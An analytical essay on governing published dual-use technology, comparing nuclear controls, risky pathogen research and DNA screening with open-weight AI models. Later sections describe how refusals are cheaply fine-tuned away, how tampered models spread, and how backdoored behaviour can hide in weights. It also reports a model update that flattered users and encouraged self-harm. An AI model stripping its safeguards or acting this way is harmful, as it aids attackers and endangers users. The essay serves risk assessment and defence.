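The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model needs large numbers of specialised chips. Few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and few organisations can train the most advanced models. In 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

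The comparison holds for training a model but fails once someone publishes the weights.

| Stage | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | Physics and the general principles of a bomb | Research papers and training methods |
| Costly production | Enrichment plants or reactors | Training on many advanced chips |
| Product | Fissile material | Weights |
| Second copy | As much production again | A file transfer |
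| Effect of theft | The owner has less material | The owner still has the file |
| Use | Consumes the material | Leaves the weights intact, but needs chips |

Controls on chips can limit who trains new models, but they can't stop people from copying a model that a company has already published. Inspecting enrichment plants would likewise be of little use if one plant's output could supply everybody. The enriched uranium that China reportedly gave Pakistan was enough for two bombs, whereas one published file can supply any number of users. Inspectors also can't track copies of a file by weighing them, as they can with uranium.

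Hardware still somewhat limits who can use the largest models, because they need expensive chips to run as well as to train. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and people can rent the chips by the hour. A company that rents out chips could check its customers, though it may not be able to see what they are running. Smaller models run on machines people already own.

In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger, a technology policy researcher, argues that people exaggerate how irreversible a release is. If the main hosting sites removed a model, she says, most people would find it very hard to get. This could prevent much casual misuse, such as making fake nude pictures. She accepts that a determined person could still find a copy, and the nuclear comparison is mostly about such people.

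### Objections to the nuclear analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects even the comparison between chips and enrichment. Nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which needs an input that nobody can get elsewhere. A few companies design and make most advanced chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed.

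Controls can still help when some smuggling gets through. Khan's network smuggled parts for years, but interceptions helped to end Libya's programme. More efficient algorithms are a stronger objection to chip controls than smuggling is. Centrifuges made enrichment much cheaper, but a bomb still needed fissile material, which inspectors could look for. If developers can train an equally capable model on fewer and more ordinary chips each year, controlling chips becomes less effective.

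Another objection is that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear technology has few major uses besides weapons and electricity, while the same AI model might help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero point out that civilian nuclear work is also easier to separate from military work, because a power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium. The separation is less firm than they suggest, since Khan learned his trade in a civilian fuel industry and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and no comparable measurement separates a dangerous model from a useful one. Controls on AI would therefore burden many more harmless users, which is a good reason to restrict only models with specific dangerous abilities.

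AI is also widely held and mostly civilian. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. The early nuclear powers owned their whole nuclear industry and could keep it secret, whereas AI companies often profit by spreading their products. These differences make AI harder to control, but they don't affect how much damage a particular model could do.

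AI Frontiers adds that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so it matters less if a rival gets a model slightly worse than the best. This is a sensible point about competition between states, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough to break into a hospital's network.

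Both articles recommend governing behaviour instead of trying to restrict access to the technology. Klyman and Piliero suggest that companies assess risks before deploying their models, and that states make agreements like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union to restrain their navies at sea. AI Frontiers prefers technical standards and existing regulators. Kemp's advice on centrifuges is similar, but he was writing about states, which are few and have trade and alliances to lose. Governments have much less influence over someone who downloads a file anonymously.

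## Biology: when a published result can become an organism

Someone with a complete bomb design still has to find uranium or plutonium, but the supplies for making a virus are ordinary goods that thousands of laboratories buy. A virus's genome, its full set of genetic instructions, can be stored as letters in a text file, and companies sell DNA made to order from such files. A living virus also makes more of itself, so inspectors can't track it by weighing the stock, and a small theft leaves the owner with as much as before.

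Biology resembles software in these respects, but it has no equivalent of the compiler that turns source code into a working program. Turning a genome into a living virus takes laboratory skill, which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. Publishing a genome therefore leaves more work to do than publishing source code and less than publishing a bomb design, and suppliers are reducing that work as they automate more of it.

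Mistakes are also hard to correct, because people facing a new virus have to wait for a vaccine and nobody can recall an organism that spreads by itself.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed about 50 million people. Decades later, researchers recovered pieces of the virus's genetic material from victims' preserved tissue. In October 2005, one team published the last part of the genome sequence in *Nature*. Another, led by Terrence Tumpey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported in *Science* that it had rebuilt the live virus.

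Tumpey's agency had already approved the experiment, so the only remaining decision was whether to publish the results. Shortly before the papers came out, the US health secretary asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts, to review them. The board could only give advice. Its members voted unanimously for publication, and *Science* added a note on the work's value and safety. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, later wrote that he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified the work.

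Supporters wanted to know why this strain had been so deadly, so that they could recognise a similar one and test drugs against it. They added that existing drugs worked against it and that many people had some immunity from its milder descendants. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the programmer Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. They argued that a genome was more dangerous to publish than a bomb design, because using it doesn't require a material like plutonium.

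Kurzweil and Joy were right about the material, but they said little about the skill required, which few laboratories had in 2005. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the published genome to do harm. That offers only limited reassurance, because the genome is still public and the skill has become more common. A decision to publish has to account for later readers, who will have better tools.

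### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them, but by 2011 about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

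In December 2011 the advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers' conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work, the first time it had made such a request. The editors were willing, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them. Officials never set one up, partly because of export and freedom of information laws. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September, before the board became involved.

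Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to halt such experiments for 60 days, but did not resume them until 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the board read revised papers, and Fouchier clarified that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board then reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

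The main argument for publishing was that health officials could look for the same changes in wild viruses. Critics doubted that many countries could collect and analyze samples fast enough to act on a warning, and feared an accident in a laboratory repeating the work. The board had no good way to settle the dispute because nobody had measured either the benefit or the risk. Its first recommendation failed because of the practical difficulty of deciding who could read the withheld pages and getting the pages to them.

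The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, much as American officials had required one for Bernstein's encryption code. He applied under protest and received the licence.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Officially, only two laboratories still keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. In January 2018 a group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that it had used DNA ordered from a company to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox that isn't known to threaten people. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

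The paper raised fears about smallpox rather than horsepox, because it seemed to show that locking up the last smallpox samples no longer guaranteed the disease's absence. Evans answered that specialists already knew such viruses could be made, and that governments would take the danger seriously only after a demonstration. Critics replied that a demonstration also encourages people with worse motives, and that Canada and Europe had already approved a safer vaccine. A World Health Organization committee concluded that the project had not needed exceptional skill, money or time, although Evans's laboratory had worked on such viruses for many years.

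US oversight did not cover the work because the funding was private, the laboratory was Canadian and horsepox was not on the US list of dangerous agents. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it after the journal's committee for dual-use research (research that can help or harm) judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The rejections delayed the paper and changed where it appeared, but did not keep the result from anyone.

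### Reviewing the experiment instead of the paper

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that biosecurity rules were developed to control materials, such as samples of germs, and work poorly for information. They advise scientists to think about dangerous results before starting an experiment, to ask how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and to release it in the way that most favours the good ones.

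Secrecy can delay the discovery that a threat is less serious than it seemed. In 2013 researchers in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. This slowed down testing by other laboratories, which eventually found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin.

Their first piece of advice is the most useful, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors, their colleagues and several reviewers know what is in it. It is also the hardest to follow, because scientists run experiments to find out what they can't predict. In another of the cases, a mouse virus turned out far deadlier than its makers expected.

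American policy has moved in this direction, usually after a scare. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that every few years someone publishes an alarming experiment and the government rushes to respond without learning from the previous episode.

| Year | US measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies had to review projects they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins |
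| 2014 | Funding pause | The government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Review framework | The health department could fund such work again after a special review |
| 2024 | Combined policy | More agents came under review, with the closest scrutiny for the most dangerous work |
| 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspended "dangerous gain-of-function" projects while officials wrote new rules |
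| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Seven kinds of outcome lost federal funding altogether |

Gain-of-function research alters an agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of such results and could seriously harm society. One of the seven banned outcomes is bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 flu, an example given by The Dispatch. The 2024 rules had only put such work under the strictest review. The 2005 reconstruction of that virus could probably not get federal funding today, and the H5N1 experiments would face the ban on making an agent more transmissible.

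Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might qualify. A single independent body reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work does not qualify. A scientist who fails to report an unexpected result of the banned kind can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only suggests that journal editors "could consider" a stricter review. It does not currently cover privately funded research, so a project like Evans's would still escape the ban.

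Even people who wanted tighter rules are uneasy about the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky pathogen research, said that agencies could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a warning from the American microbiologists' society that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is typical, the rules are stopping much work that could never start a pandemic.

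Work done entirely on a computer is mostly exempt, even when it produces designs for new agents. The ban applies once a proposal includes making the agent. This distinction makes sense if a design is harmless until someone builds it, but someone who isn't applying for a federal grant could still build it.

### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from companies instead of making them themselves. A company can therefore stop a published sequence from becoming an organism, because it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Unlike uranium inspectors, who have to look for hidden facilities, the company receives the sequence and a delivery address from the customer.

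Companies that belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders since 2009 and say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening is one of the least burdensome controls on a dangerous technology because honest customers hardly notice it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count it among the chokepoints that need stricter oversight as AI spreads expert knowledge.

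The first gap is that screening DNA orders is largely voluntary. A company that skips it saves money and may attract customers who dislike questions. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from firms that screen, but the rule did not apply to anyone spending private money. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Some laboratories also now own benchtop machines that make DNA, so no outside company sees what they are making unless the manufacturer builds in a check.

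Screening also depends on recognising what is dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. The researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft or at DNA companies, treated the problem like a software flaw. They told the programs' makers and helped them write a patch before publishing. The patched programs caught, on average, 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have worked.

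This is the closest biology has come to coordinated disclosure. It worked because the flaw was in software that a few firms could update, and the same approach would not have fixed a weakness in the human immune system. The researchers also withheld the most sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation, holds them and decides which applicants may see which part. *Science* had found no such arrangement for the H5N1 papers thirteen years earlier. The new arrangement has a lasting administrator and dedicated funding, but it covers only one paper.

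### Models trained on genomes

Biologists also train AI models directly on genomes and proteins. These models learn patterns in sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can predict the effect of changing a sequence or propose new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety has to come from controls around them.

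One way to control a biological model is to leave some data out of its training, as some developers do with language models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the protein model ESM3 excluded viral proteins, and that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Both models became noticeably worse at tasks involving the excluded viruses but remained usable for the rest of biology.

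However, Evo 2's weights are public, and some of the same researchers later fine-tuned it on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. These test results don't show that the model could design a working virus, but they are evidence that leaving data out of training protects an open model only while the data are hard to get.

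Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data through five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions. Levels 1 to 3 would rise from general information about viruses to measurements of what makes human viruses spread or cause disease, and Level 4 would cover data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. At the upper levels, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure system and take away only results that had been checked. Hospitals and health services already let researchers study patients' records this way.

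The proposal could help people who favour open models, because developers can release a model's weights with less worry if nobody can easily get the data needed to add a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements to matter most, but acknowledge that this central assumption may be wrong. Several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and a great many sequences are public. The controls would apply mainly to new data, so they may slow the growth of these abilities without removing what models can already learn.

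*BioTIER* (2026) proposes similar grades for the answers language models give. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from almost everyone, answer sensitive ones for verified scientists and answer the rest freely. This would spare biologists many pointless refusals, but the necessary identity checks are not yet in general use for AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that the difficulty of operating a specialised model is also less of a barrier than it was, because AI agents can increasingly run such models for people who couldn't do it themselves.

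### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

A language model might also supply the advice a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). Several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out, based on their tests, that their models would meaningfully help novices trying to make weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

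*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

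So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills by watching others.

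The gap was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that required no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

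Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute the natural reading of the two trials, which is that AI supplies the knowledge and manual skill remains the obstacle. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the 153-person trial. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials and only 12 as having finished, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. The review found that only 29 had used a plan that could work, and that the models had often given bad advice on a step that required no laboratory skill.

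Of those 29 people, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Novices in general may do worse, since the people who got the plan right were probably more able to begin with. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, but poor evidence about the models people use now. Forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement (Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

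Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build it, stock it and deal with some breakdowns, and its makers didn't test whether a novice could do anything dangerous with it. If such laboratories sell their services, they will be able to check customers and orders as DNA companies do, but they will also have the same reasons to skip those checks.

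### Vaccines and failed attacks

In his July reply for Anthropic, Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines, to support his warning that defence against an engineered virus would take years.

The history of those vaccines only partly supports him. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. As defenders of open data argue, publication let companies around the world start work without waiting for a sample or for permission. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this point, and would lift their restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

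Testing, manufacturing and delivering the vaccines took much longer than designing them. Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, after large trials had shown that they worked, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better AI would shorten the design stage, which already takes only days, much more than the trials, manufacturing or injections. An international coalition wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would save many lives, but countries had already reported more than two million cases 100 days after the coronavirus genome was published in 2020.

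The record of bioterrorism is more comforting. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. Would-be attackers have mostly lacked skill, which AI might supply.

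Astral Codex Ten expects a warning before any catastrophe, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments will clamp down as soon as a small AI-assisted attack kills someone. The blog concedes that attempts are rare and progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

Contagious agents pose a further difficulty. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants ten times as many victims needs roughly ten times as much of it, and early efforts would probably be small. With a contagious virus, the number of victims depends far less on how much the attacker makes, so the first successful attack could be catastrophic, with only failures before it.

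## AI model weights: what outsiders can inspect, change and remove

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model as soon as they load the file onto suitable chips, whereas turning a virus's downloaded genome into an organism still takes skill and equipment. In that respect, weights are more like a packaged program than like source code. But packaged programs are hard to change, and people often change models by training them further. The comparison with software therefore depends on whether a user wants to run the model or change it.

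| Operation | Source code | Packaged program | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | After translating it for the machine | At once | At once, with enough hardware |
| Read it | Line by line | With difficulty | Hardly at all, though people can probe it |
| Change it | By editing the text | With difficulty | By further training, with side effects that are hard to predict |
| Combine two people's changes | Routine | Rarely possible | Possible, often with some loss |
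| Rebuild it from its ingredients | Cheap | Impossible without the source | Only with the training data, the training code and a great many chips |

### Probing instead of reading

A programmer can search a misbehaving program's source code for the lines responsible. A model's weights are billions of numbers, not readable instructions, so outsiders have to study the model by experiment. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, run it on chosen inputs and record the numbers it computes along the way. They can then change some of those numbers and see how the answer changes.

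Tse and colleagues point out that some of this work is impossible through a hosted service, which normally returns only the answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A downloaded model also stays the same, so a second team can repeat an experiment on the model the first team used.

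Outsiders can find faults in an open model more easily than they can explain them. When Andres Freund noticed slow logins, he could trace them to a backdoor in xz, an open-source compression tool. Someone who notices that a model overuses the word "delve" might suspect that its training data included a lot of formal Nigerian English, but can't check without seeing the data. Deliberate tampering is also harder to find in weights than in source code. Many people may modify and repackage an open model before it reaches a user, and any of them could train in a hidden behaviour that nobody would find by reading the weights.

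### Building on someone else's model

The "delve" example comes from *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), which argues that open-weight models lack two practices that helped open-source software succeed. One is the pull request, a proposed change that a project can merge into its main version. Intel and AMD send Linux the code that supports their chips, and all Linux users benefit. The other is the fork, a copy that other developers develop separately. Apple built the core of macOS from published Unix code.

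Nobel and colleagues think both practices require the training data. Nobody can reconstruct that data from the weights, because training keeps only part of the information in it. Without the data, outsiders can't retrain the model with a different design or reliably predict how a change will affect the rest of its behaviour. For example, they could adjust Meta's Llama 2 but couldn't have turned it into Llama 3.

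Fine-tuning is popular. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. But fine-tuned models aren't merged into a common version as changes to Linux are, so people have to redo their adjustments when the original developer releases a better model.

People can also merge models by combining the weights of two versions with a common ancestor. This is less dependable than merging code, and a related experiment suggests why. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a separate add-on to one model for each of four subjects, and the model generally got worse when they switched on several together. Two programmers' changes can also conflict, but someone can read both and resolve them.

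Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is the strongest evidence against Nobel and colleagues. The new model can have a different design, and its builders don't need the original training data. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Distillation also works on closed models, although their owners can try to detect it and block the accounts involved.

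Missing data is only one obstacle for outsiders. A volunteer with all of Llama's training data still could not afford to retrain it, whereas DeepSeek built a strong model without Meta's data because it had its own data, staff and chips. Nobel and colleagues are right that people can't contribute to a model the way they contribute to Linux, but they overstated how much outsiders depend on the original developer.

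### Old copies and corrected versions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because it published that model's weights in August. OpenAI could release a corrected model, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

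Before release, developers of open and closed models can make the same fixes. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biology filters turned off. The model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and a week later had an updated version that refused every such request. The model came out on 17 November. An open-weight developer could have made the same correction in that time. If testers had found the problem a month later, after release, only the developer of a closed model could have corrected every copy.

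A software patch works largely because users want it. The same is true of fixes for some faults in AI models. A clinic that finds its model giving bad advice about doses will want the corrected version, and may be able to correct the model itself through further training, much as Google fixed Heartbleed on its own servers. Tse and colleagues worry that such fixes will spread unevenly, because many products rely on a few base models and each product's developer has to adopt the fix.

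A patch does much less when the fault is that a model helps attackers. WannaCry hit people who were slow to install Microsoft's patch, so users had a reason to install it quickly. The person who keeps an old version of a model may be an attacker who wants the extra help it gives.

Permanence also benefits honest users. A developer can't withdraw a downloaded model that a business relies on, or alter one halfway through a researcher's experiment.

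### A working capability in a file

A set of weights is close to a finished tool, unlike a research paper about training, which is closer to a general idea. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it or knowing how to do it.

What a user needs besides the model depends on the harm. Someone who gets advice about viruses from a model still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one, while a model that can break into a network by itself leaves much less for the user to do. The largest models also need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group could rent out a modified copy to people who lack both the hardware and the expertise.

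### Taking the safeguards off

Whoever runs a downloaded model can switch off its external filters but has to train away its refusals, which are part of the model itself. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, then use much less training to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues compared this later training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can remove the refusals. Lermen and colleagues did this to a large version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

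Users can also sometimes get closed models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered. But a company that runs such a service can inspect what customers train on and close their accounts.

Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless text sometimes makes it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

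Once somebody has removed a model's refusals, they can publish the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sharing changes works about as well here as it does in open-source software. The difficulty of improving a model does little to stop these users, because they mostly want an ability it already has.

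### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

If users can remove refusals cheaply, counting how often the published model refuses is a poor measure of the risk of releasing it. Testers need to measure what the model can do after a determined attacker has retrained it.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out whether attackers could train the model to a level of danger the company calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

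In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded an open-weight model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking exercises.

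Retraining greatly improved the model's scores on several biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. OpenAI had already judged its closed o3 model to be below High. On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

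The hacking training achieved very little. The model scored slightly higher on professional-level exercises, by a margin that could be chance, and failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. It lost time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High capability in biology or hacking.

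This was a much better test than counting refusals, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But it can show only the minimum an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they had not restored the biology text that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and describes this limitation as a particular problem for open-weight developers, who can't act on what they learn after release.

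The results will also become less reliable over time. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss in 2027 can retrain it with methods that nobody had in 2025, and the scores don't cover the stronger open-weight models released since. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

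Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove and to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models. They often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods fail within several hundred training steps when other people test them. Each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on one family of these safeguards and suggests that cryptography or changes to a model's structure may be more promising.

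Another approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each, small by current standards. They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The checking used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

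O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess. The filtered models did much worse on the remaining questions than an unfiltered one, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models continued to resist retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the earlier methods had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which undid one of those methods, made no difference to the filtered models.

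An attacker could still do that much retraining, which took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting the right text. Another team spent over $200,000 producing the stand-in questions and documents, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. It is reasonable to hope this would hold attackers back, but one person could assemble the material and share it with the others. Controls on biological data, like those Bloomfield and colleagues proposed, would therefore make filtering more useful.

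Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information, and the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that a different safeguard added after training prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because experts search better than novices and the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

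Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the same models and found that the advantage of filtering can disappear or reverse. They could run these tests because O'Brien and colleagues had published the models. This supports the July letter's claim that openness helps outsiders test and strengthen safeguards, which Amodei had doubted. But these were small research models, weaker than others already available, so the work does not support releasing the most capable ones.

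Other results are also mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This may be because half a dataset is enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, and complain that companies seldom report how much they removed.

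Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by also training the model, during its original training, to predict text on the unwanted subject poorly. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have after filtering alone. Other groups will have to attack this method before anyone can rely on it, given what happened to earlier claims.

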